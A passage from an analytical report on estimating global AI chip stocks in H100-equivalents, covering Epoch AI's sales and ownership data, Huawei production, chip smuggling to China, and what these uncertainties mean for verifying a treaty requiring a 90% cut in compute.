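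Nvidia's slide listed six million Blackwells because the company counted dies, and each Blackwell contains two. If a treaty didn't define "chip", its count could be off by a factor of two even if no one cheated. Nvidia's figure for the H100 and H200 isn't a fully independent test of the model. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the researchers corrected a programming error and found that their count now exceeded Nvidia's disclosure, so they raised their assumed prices to bring the count back down.

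Combining the two methods should reduce the error, provided they do not share inputs. If the sales method has a typical error of 15% and the production method 23%, a properly weighted average of the two would have an error of about 13%, still well above the 5% that Greenblatt's commenters discussed.

### Why in-house chips are harder to count

Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so it reports the revenue every quarter, and customers and analysts discuss the prices. Google designs its TPUs mainly for its own data centres and pays the chip company Broadcom to arrange their manufacture, so Epoch AI has to start its TPU estimate from Broadcom's accounts.

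Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of the $13 billion to Google. Nobody publishes TPU prices, so Epoch AI estimates what each model costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. It considers margins of 50% and 65% both plausible. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at the lower margin and $2,860 at the higher one.

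The split between models matters even more. At Epoch AI's median prices, $1 billion buys about 370,000 of the older TPU v5e chips, equivalent to 74,000 H100e, or 244,000 of the newer v6e chips, equivalent to 226,000 H100e. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when Google had switched from one model to the next. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%.

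Amazon does not publish quarterly revenue for its Trainium chips. Epoch AI first used the size of two large data centres that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic to estimate that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. In a note in its January 2026 data, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that the number was above two million. In February Amazon announced, in one sentence of an earnings report, that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI then lowered its estimate by 44%, which removed about 740,000 H100e, or nearly 4% of its world total. This revision was more than three times the permitted error for a 90% cut.

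The next table shows how the uncertainty differs between makers. It gives Epoch AI's estimates, from its January 2026 data, for one chip from each maker in the third quarter of 2024. To produce the ranges, Epoch AI draws a random value for each uncertain input, recalculates the total, repeats this many times and reports the middle 90% of the results.

| Chip | Estimated shipments (physical chips) | 90% range | Range relative to the estimate |
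|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 791,000 | 676,000–930,000 | −15% to +18% |
| AMD MI300X | 94,000 | 75,000–119,000 | −20% to +26% |
| Google TPU v5e | 358,000 | 216,000–535,000 | −40% to +49% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 100,000 | 87,500–125,000 | −13% to +25% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 125,000 | None given | |

The Huawei range looks narrow only because Epoch AI had no revenue model for Huawei, and the researchers warn readers not to take it literally. Amazon has no range because nobody had modelled the uncertainty. For most ranges in the dataset, the top is about twice the bottom, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

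Adding up four quarters would halve a typical 16% error if the quarterly errors were independent, but not if they all came from the same wrong assumption about price.

### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that the makers it covers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of them that year. Its first published total, in January 2026, was a little over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Most of the increase probably comes from adding the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of that quarter's shipments, shows a total of 4.5 million H100e, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google.

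The 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI are probably also H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because they attribute only 1.12 million of them to China, while Epoch AI's best estimates for Huawei alone add up to 1.25 million physical chips in 2024 and 2025. If the total is in H100-equivalents, so is their estimate of roughly a million untraced chips.

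The total leaves out chips from some makers. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design, most of them probably much slower than an H100, and Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups also make AI chips. Epoch AI thinks all of these chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. This is a judgement based on fairly limited research, and 10% is a lot to leave out if a treaty requires a deep cut. The treaty would have to cover these chips too, or owners would have a reason to switch to them.

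Epoch AI last updated its sales data on 24 November 2026. Its October analysis, listed on its *AI chips* page, found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Growth at that rate from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 would add about 22 million over the next three quarters and bring cumulative sales to roughly 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026. This projection could easily be wrong by several million. In the January data, the cumulative total had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would give about 49 million. Google's figures fit the lower projection reasonably well. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100e. That would be 22% of the projected sales for that quarter, the same as Google's share in Voronoi's chart.

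At the projected rate, makers were selling about three million H100e a month by the third quarter, with each month's sales equal to 7% of all they had ever sold. The published figures also lag behind sales. When Epoch AI wrote its October analysis, Nvidia's latest accounts ended in July, before the company had recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips. Nvidia may have sold around six million H100e in the three missing months.

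*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, used the expected growth of packaging and memory production to predict a world stock of 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's total for 2025 is about 11% higher. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total for 2026 would be about 53 million, a third above the forecast for that year.

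Dean's and Epoch AI's estimates agree less closely for earlier years than for 2025. Dean's total for the end of 2023 was four million H100e, while Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1.6 million. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI's data start in 2022 and include only Nvidia and Google before 2024. Dean also converts chips into H100e slightly differently. These early differences become a smaller share of the total as the stock grows. Two million H100e was half of Dean's total for 2023 but would be only about 5% of the projected total for September 2026.

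### From chips sold to chips that still exist

A destruction agreement applies to the stock of chips, which differs from the sales total in several ways. The stock includes chips that have been made but not yet sold. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of 2025, probably hoping to sell them in China. Epoch AI's sales figures exclude these chips, which are equal to 700,000 H100e, or 3.5% of the world's cumulative sales.

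Nvidia's accounts suggest that it also held other unsold chips. In January 2026 it had $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost, of which the H200s account for about $2.45 billion. If three quarters of the rest was Blackwell chips at $6,400 each, Epoch AI's estimate for the B200, Nvidia had about 740,000 of them. The real number was probably lower, because most were likely B300s, which cost more to make. Most of these chips would have reached customers within months, but on the day of a baseline count Nvidia would still have held them, and any total based on sales would have missed them.

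Accounting rules can make chips harder to count. After the United States restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia reduced the book value of its unsold H20s by $1.9 billion, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000–700,000 chips. The chips still existed and worked despite the lower valuation.

Other chips have been sold but are not yet running. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that Nvidia and Broadcom record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The assembler then has to build and ship the server, and installation in a data centre can take further weeks or months. If the whole process takes two months, about three million H100e had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025, or 15% of all sales up to then. An estimate based on electricity use would miss these chips. A treaty should still count them, since their owners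 could switch them on a few weeks after everyone else had destroyed theirs.

Failed and retired chips, by contrast, make Epoch AI's totals too high, because it does not subtract them. Epoch AI suggests that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, but notes that the exact figure is controversial. So far the effect on estimates of the world's computing power is probably small. The 3.2 million chips sold in 2022 and 2023 amount to only 1.6 million H100e. Even if all of them had been out of use by the end of 2025, the total of 20 million H100e would fall by 8%, and by September 2026 they would make up less than 4% of the projected total. The error would be larger in a count of physical chips, because the oldest chips are also the slowest.

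The stock is young because sales have grown fast. When sales multiply by 2.5 every year, the average H100-equivalent ever sold is about 13 months old. If 5% of working chips failed each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 5% of all the computing power sold would have been lost. At 1% a year, the loss would be about 1%, which is close to the entire permitted error for a 90% cut.

A cap that stopped new deliveries would change this. The existing chips would keep ageing with no new ones to lower the average age, and if 5% failed each year, about 23% would have failed after five years. An estimate based on the original sales records would then be 29% too high.

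## Counting China's chips

Analysts can estimate the world's stock of AI chips mainly from chipmakers' sales, but published sales cover only part of China's stock. China has imported some chips legally, mostly from Nvidia, made others domestically, mostly at Huawei, and obtained more through unreported smuggling. By the end of 2025, it probably had about 1.9 million H100e in total, but the figure could be as low as 1.3 million or as high as 2.9 million.

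### Legal imports

The US government stopped sales of the fastest AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips, until the government banned those too in October 2023. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts Nvidia's sales to China in the year between the two bans at more than $9 billion. That total includes chips that few customers use for AI, and nobody has published a precise breakdown.

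A rough conversion is still possible, because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100. At $28,200 each, the average H100 price used earlier, $9 billion would buy about 320,000 H800s. A third of that would buy about 107,000, and half about 160,000. The middle figure is little more than a guess.

Imports of Nvidia's slower H20 are easier to count. Epoch AI estimates that between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) takes SemiAnalysis's estimate of one million H20s for 2024 and adds 460,000 for 2025, calculated by dividing $5.25 billion of sales by a price of $11,500. At 0.15 H100e per chip, 1.46 million H20s come to 219,000 H100e. The close agreement is reassuring, though both calculations rely largely on Nvidia's revenue.

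Legal imports up to the end of 2025 therefore come to about 380,000 H100e, with a range of roughly 330,000 to 540,000. This total leaves out chips bought before October 2022, most of which were far slower than an H100.

The legal supply could have doubled in 2026. In January the US Commerce Department began licensing exports of the H200, which counts as one H100e, case by case and with caps on volume. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Beijing then approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and reports indicated that more than 400,000 chips could reach China's leading AI firms. Chinese cloud companies had reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands more.

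Approvals and orders don't show how many chips were delivered. IFP reported that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, then halted production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. Later that month, its chief executive said production would restart. Estimates of the number of H200s in China could differ by several hundred thousand depending on which of these figures an analyst used. This part of the stock should be the easiest for governments to count, since Washington licenses each sale and Beijing approves each purchase.

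### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

Huawei has generally kept its production secret, so outsiders rely on leaks and on models of its suppliers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) of SemiAnalysis, estimated that the company would make 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C, its best chip at the time. Bloomberg's sources put the number of 910Cs at about 300,000 and said Huawei would have up to one million Ascend dies in 2025, according to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report republished by Gulf News.

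Most of the confusion comes from the difference between dies and finished chips. A 910C contains two dies, while the older 910B contains one. Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 dies. If the other 400,000 all went into 910Bs, Huawei would have made 700,000 finished chips, which is not far from SemiAnalysis's total. The gap between the two estimates therefore depends heavily on the unit:

| What is compared, for 2025 | SemiAnalysis | Bloomberg | SemiAnalysis is higher by |
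|---|---|---|---|
| 910Cs only | 653,000 | 300,000 | 118% |
| All finished Ascends | 805,000 | 700,000 | 15% |
| Dies | 1,458,000 | 1,000,000 | 46% |
| H100e | 550,000 | 360,000 | 54% |

The last row shows the gap of about 50% that a commenter on Greenblatt's post cited. It comes from another IFP report, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025). *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* converts five estimates of Huawei's output into equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a chip worth about 3.8 H100s on the report's measure. SemiAnalysis's estimate comes to 146,000 B300 equivalents and Bloomberg's to 95,000. The two sources roughly agree on how many chips Huawei made but disagree on how many were the faster kind.

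Bloomberg's figures also include dies that Huawei already had in inventory, and they depend on the company's own estimates of how many would fail. Some of the million dies may not have become chips in 2025.

US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. If those were all 910Cs, they would provide about 150,000 H100e, less than half of Bloomberg's figure and little more than a quarter of SemiAnalysis's. Patel and colleagues considered the official number "significantly off the mark".

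Different definitions might explain part of this. The officials may have left out the 910B, or chips that Huawei assembled from foreign-made dies. Bloomberg's sources also said that Huawei had offered customers 200,000 910Cs and reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. An estimate based on chips offered for sale would miss the reserved chips, which a treaty partner would most want to know about.

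Other estimates are closer to SemiAnalysis's. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a forecast by Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, of 700,000 chips across the 910A, 910B and 910C. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei's production put the 2025 total at 800,000. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* called 800,000 a very aggressive assumption and double the highest public estimates, so specialists were apparently not all comparing the same set of estimates.

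### Stockpiled dies and the memory limit

Counting wafers at SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, would not have been enough to count China's AI chips in 2025, because Huawei also had a large stock of dies made in Taiwan. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, ordered almost three million of these dies from TSMC as if they were for its own products and passed them to Huawei, which the United States had barred from buying them.

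Patel and colleagues estimate that this Taiwanese stock held more than 2.9 million dies, and that the Ascends finished in 2024 and 2025 contained roughly two million. Even if a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed only 2.5 million, so the stock could have supplied every Ascend it made in those two years. Adamson and colleagues point out that all known teardowns of Huawei's AI chips have found TSMC dies, and that estimates of Chinese production generally come from models of factory capacity. SMIC's contribution in 2025 could have been large or close to nothing.

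Outsiders don't know SMIC's yield either. Rakesh estimated about 30% for the 910C, while Adamson and colleagues cite reports ranging from 5% to 20%. The same wafers would produce six times as many good dies at 30% as at 5%.

Memory gives a better limit on how many chips Huawei could make, because until recently almost all of its memory came from abroad. Before the American controls, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, including 11.4 million bought directly from Samsung. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei had plenty of dies but would finish only 805,000 Ascends in 2025 because it lacked memory. They estimated that it would have finished 1,175,000 with enough memory.

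The same stockpile can be used to estimate how many chips Huawei could still make. Epoch AI did this for the start of 2026, and its steps can be followed with simple arithmetic:

| Step | Memory (million gigabytes) |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes | 208 |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 166 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including packaging losses | 122 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 45 |

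At 128 gigabytes per 910C, and with a fifth of the packages failing, the remaining memory is enough for about 280,000 chips. But this estimate is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in either changes it a lot. It assumes Huawei received 80% of the stacks. The remaining memory would be enough for 410,000 chips if Huawei received 90%, and only 150,000 if it received 70%.

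Smuggled memory makes the limit less reliable. Epoch AI estimates how much was smuggled using the accounts of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly sold restricted memory to China. It treats their revenue above the normal level as sales of smuggled memory and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. On these assumptions, the memory smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

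A total for China's domestic production also needs a figure for companies other than Huawei, such as Cambricon. According to Adamson and colleagues, the investment firm Bernstein thought these companies produced half as much as Huawei in 2025. But Epoch AI assumes that Huawei has about 80% of domestic output, which means the others produce about a quarter as much as Huawei.

SemiAnalysis's figure of 507,000 Ascend chips for 2024, mostly 910Bs, is equivalent to about 200,000 H100e. If Huawei's 2025 output was midway between the Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis figures and other makers added a quarter, China produced about 820,000 H100e across 2024 and 2025. The total falls to about 440,000 with the US officials' figure for 2025, and rises to 1.13 million with SemiAnalysis's figure and Bernstein's larger allowance for other makers.

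### Huawei's output in 2026

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg disagreed about whether Huawei's output would rise or fall in 2026. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected the foreign memory to run out and thought CXMT, China's main memory maker, could supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies, or 1.6 million dies altogether.

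| Estimate for 2026 | Finished chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 235,000 |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 700,000 | 610,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI's later estimate is far higher mainly because Huawei changed the design of its chips. Half of the 1.5 million chips in the estimate are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses ordinary memory that CXMT can make in quantity. Patel and colleagues had considered this option but rejected it because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading AI models. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use up the foreign stockpile and the memory smuggled in 2025. Only about 240,000 chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and the remaining 80,000 use smuggled memory.

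A scarce component limits production only as long as the chip's designer cannot do without it, and analysts would have to repeat the calculation for each new chip. The estimate of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship, so it is not really a measurement.

These additions would soon make a baseline from the end of 2025 out of date. Chinese production would add 1.1 million H100e in 2026, based on Epoch AI's figure for Huawei plus a quarter for other Chinese makers. Another 400,000 H200s would bring the increase to 1.5 million H100e, so China's stock would grow by about 80% in a year even without any smuggling.

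### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

The largest uncertainty is how many chips entered China in breach of American export controls. In April 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate based on two kinds of evidence. Diversion evidence shows chips leaving the legal supply chain outside China, and resale evidence shows dealers selling them inside China. Almost every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two kinds of evidence should give about the same total.

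The researchers listed 12 cases of diversion from indictments and press investigations. These involve about 157,000 physical chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of the computing power. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to 141,000 H100e. The prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the buyer's orders ended up there.

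The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed servers equivalent to about 86,000. This is a small material balance, which compares what came in with what is there to find what is missing. The missing 50,000 chips amount to 111,000 H100e. Their absence from the catalogue does not prove that they are in China, and Epoch AI allows for anywhere from none to all of them having gone there.

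The researchers then adjust for false or exaggerated reports and for smuggling that nobody has detected. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the second adjustment. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others gives 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI's central assumption is that reports are 80% accurate, which reduces this to 153,000. The total then depends on what share of all smuggling the known cases represent:

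| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation uses the same random-draw method as its chip sales estimates. It gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the simplified version's results. The simulation uses a median detection rate of about 25%, with a range given as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. Detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced the choice of rate. The researchers argue that chip smuggling is easier to detect than many other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

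The resale method multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Reporters for *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and contacted 25, while *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025. It assumes each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months when the H20 was banned, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these dealers. If 75 dealers each sold 2,000 chips a year, they would sell 150,000 in all, and the total number smuggled would be about 183,000.

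This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Dealers may exaggerate their sales to reporters, and any chips they trade among themselves could be counted more than once. But reporters would have trouble finding a large company that arranged its own imports without advertising for sellers.

Epoch AI combines the two results by averaging the random draws, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because its cases include specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both distributions have a long upper tail, so averaging them raises the median, bringing it closer to the resale median than the weights alone would. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the errors in the two methods are largely unrelated. Since both methods depend on what journalists and investigators discovered,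 the real uncertainty may be wider.

The estimate of 660,000 H100e equals about 466,000 physical chips. In 2025, the number of chips rose by about two thirds from the previous year, but their computing power tripled because smugglers moved many of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

### Other evidence on smuggling

Epoch AI reports that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small but would grow. Chinese companies had only just lost legal access to the A800 and H800 then. CSIS cites reporting that those chips were so close to the A100 and H100 they were based on that there had been effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling.

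By 2025 CNAS thought the trade had grown a great deal. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled small orders through shell companies and larger ones through cloud companies set up as fronts. The researchers also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable.

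Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000 chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates the cumulative total at 452,000 H100e, also well within Epoch AI's range. But the three estimates share much of their method and evidence. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent counts would be.

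C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for individual transactions instead of modelling the total. In September 2026 it reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, the price implied by the university purchases, those shipments would contain roughly 450 chips.

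Together that is about 500 chips, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's total. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips named explicitly in the records. The study is good evidence that these routes exist but gives little indication of how many chips pass through them. If public documents reveal one chip in a thousand, analysts cannot use them to tell whether China has 300,000 smuggled H100e or 1.6 million.

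### The combined range

The figures below add these parts together. They are in H100e as of the end of 2025 and exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source of chips | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 330,000 | 380,000 | 540,000 |
| Domestic production | 440,000 | 820,000 | 1,130,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Sum | 1,060,000 | 1,860,000 | 3,270,000 |

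The central figures for legal imports and domestic production add up to 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI implies a similar total when it says that the nearly 300,000 H100e in known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Smuggled chips are about 35% of the stock, based on the central figures.

The three parts are unlikely to all be at their lowest values, or all at their highest, at once. If their errors are independent, the total ranges from about 1.3 million to 2.9 million, or from 29% below the central estimate to 54% above it. This calculation is rough because only the smuggling range comes from a statistical model. The other two ranges come from disagreements between sources and from guesses about Nvidia's revenue.

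An estimate accurate to within 5% would run from 1.77 million to 1.95 million. The actual range is about eight times as wide. Better information on smuggling would narrow it most, but even if analysts knew the exact number of smuggled chips, the total would still be uncertain by about 20% in either direction, mostly because of Huawei.

### A 90% cut based on the visible chips

Suppose an agreement required China to destroy 90% of its chips, but the baseline counted only the 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production. China would destroy 1.08 million H100e and keep the other 120,000, plus all 660,000 smuggled H100e. The 780,000 it kept would be 42% of its true stock instead of the intended 10%. The leftover formula gives the same result for an uncounted share of 35%.

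| Smuggled chips (H100e) | Uncounted share | Left after the cut (H100e) | Share of true stock left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 410,000 | 28% |
| 660,000 | 35% | 780,000 | 42% |
| 1,600,000 | 57% | 1,720,000 | 61% |

Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips to the baseline would not solve the problem. The United States might insist on a baseline of 1.86 million H100e and require China to destroy a fixed 1.67 million. If smugglers had brought in only 290,000, China would own 1.49 million and could not comply even by destroying everything. If they had brought in 1.6 million, China would own 2.8 million and still have 1.13 million, or 40%, after complying.

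However, the 42% figure applies to a count made entirely from outside China. Smuggled chips are hard to trace on their way into the country, but many are presumably now in ordinary data centres. If China declared those data centres, inspectors would count the chips there like any others. Only the chips at undeclared sites would then go uncounted, and their share might be far less than 35%.

### What a government might know

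The American government has information that these researchers lack. It can see export licences and demand sales records from Nvidia, and it knows about investigations before they become public. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the suspect company long before prosecutors published the indictment. Officials therefore knew before outsiders did about a case that now provides half of the computing power in Epoch AI's list, and they may know about others that are still secret.

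But there is little public sign that Washington had an accurate count. In June 2025 CNAS was still urging the government to make chip smuggling a priority for the intelligence agencies and to set up a joint team to measure its scale. The Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls had a budget of $191 million for all its work. If Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, the officials' ceiling of 200,000 was a quarter of the actual number, unless they were counting something narrower. Their public figure was the least accurate of the main estimates, though they may have had better ones in private.

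The Chinese government is much better placed than outsiders to count China's chips. It can ask Huawei for production records and require data centres to report what they have installed. Selling smuggled chips is not illegal within China, so owners have no obvious reason to fear punishment there for reporting them. They might still worry that the US government would obtain the list and that they would lose their foreign suppliers as a result. The Chinese government may therefore not have a complete count either, although it could probably get one much faster than anyone else.

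## Tracing chips to owners, developers and data centres

A few American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so researchers can trace most chips to their owners using company accounts and suppliers' statements. It is harder to find the data centres that hold the chips. It is also harder to find out which AI developers use them, because developers rent many of their chips from other companies.

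### From sales to owners

Epoch AI starts with its estimates of chip sales and divides them among the buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys. It does disclose that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. These are the "hyperscalers", the companies with the biggest data centres: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

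Epoch AI splits that half between companies using financial analysts' figures. By their estimates, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Nvidia sold roughly 2.67 million H100s and H200s that year, and 21% of them is 561,000. Adjusting for the lower prices that large customers pay raises the estimate for Microsoft to about 585,000. The research firm Omdia, one of the sources for the 21%, put Microsoft's purchases at 485,000. Epoch AI uses Omdia's figures for the ratios between companies and takes the total from its own sales model.

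Estimates for Meta are further apart. Omdia estimated 224,000 chips for 2024, while the same calculation using Meta's 11% share of revenue gives about 305,000. Meta announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 that year, but it never confirmed that it did.

Epoch AI checks its estimates of Nvidia's customers against their capital spending. Meta's spending rose so fast in 2025 that, if Meta had stayed at 11% of Nvidia's revenue, it would have been spending a shrinking share of its budget on Nvidia. That seemed unlikely during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, but it leases its data centres and spends most of its capital on equipment. Epoch AI therefore estimates that Oracle accounted for 7–8% of Nvidia's chip sales in 2025, or just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months. About half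 of those would have gone to Oracle's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, which seems reasonable.

The cloud company CoreWeave's chips are much easier to count. In its stock-market filing, CoreWeave reported that it was running 250,000 chips at the end of 2024, with a power capacity of 360 megawatts. For 2025 it reported only power, which rose to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converted the increase into chips and estimated that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 3% in either direction. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have earned $4.93 billion during the year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

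Outsiders can therefore probably count one company's chips to within 5% if it publishes enough. But the 781,000 covers only chips already running. Epoch AI's total rises 9%, to 852,000, when it includes chips CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed, so for CoreWeave the choice of which chips to count affects the total more than counting error does.

### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

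Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around five million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together hold 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The last two rows of the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who took them from the same dataset.

| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of total |
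|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 million | 71% |
| – including Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| – including Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

The table also confirms that the 20.2 million "chips" in Koopmanschap and Barten are H100-equivalents. They wrote that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to named companies, and the table's figures for the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI add up to 15.7 million H100e.

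The companies in the first five rows are all American. Together they have 15.7 million H100e, more than eight times the central estimate of 1.86 million for China, which includes smuggled chips. China's range is 1.3 to 2.9 million, so the American total could be five to twelve times as large. The fivefold and tenfold leads cited earlier both fall within that range.

"Everyone else" covers dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, research laboratories and firms that buy their own chips. It also includes chips smuggled to China. Epoch AI assumes that none of these came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, and that most passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. Its median estimate of 660,000 H100e would be a fifth of this row, and its upper estimate of 1.6 million would be nearly half.

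### The 5% correction

Epoch AI launched the ownership dataset on 6 April 2026 and corrected it nine days later. The researchers calculate "everyone else" by subtracting each named owner's chips from the world total. Because of stale and inconsistent data, they had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, so those chips appeared under both Oracle and "everyone else". According to Epoch AI, this had inflated the total by around one million H100e, or about 5%.

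The correction probably explains a discrepancy in Epoch AI's publications. In an early summary, Epoch AI said the five hyperscalers controlled about two thirds of the world's compute, but its later figure is 71%. Dividing the hyperscalers' 14.3 million H100e by 21.2 million instead of 20.2 million gives 67%.

An error of 5% is as large as the margin that one of Greenblatt's commenters hoped intelligence agencies could achieve. This one was a bookkeeping mistake, so better information about Nvidia or Oracle would not have prevented it. Epoch AI's 90% ranges don't account for such mistakes, because they reflect only uncertainty about prices, shares and sales.

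The mistake inflated only the estimate for chips with no named owner, from about 3.4 million H100e to 4.4 million. Negotiators worried about hidden chips would have looked at that estimate first, and might have accused someone of hiding a million H100e that did not exist. Comparing the owners' total with Epoch AI's separate sales total would have exposed the mistake, and the correction brought the two back into line. A government that relied on a single secret count could not make this comparison.

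### Finding the buildings

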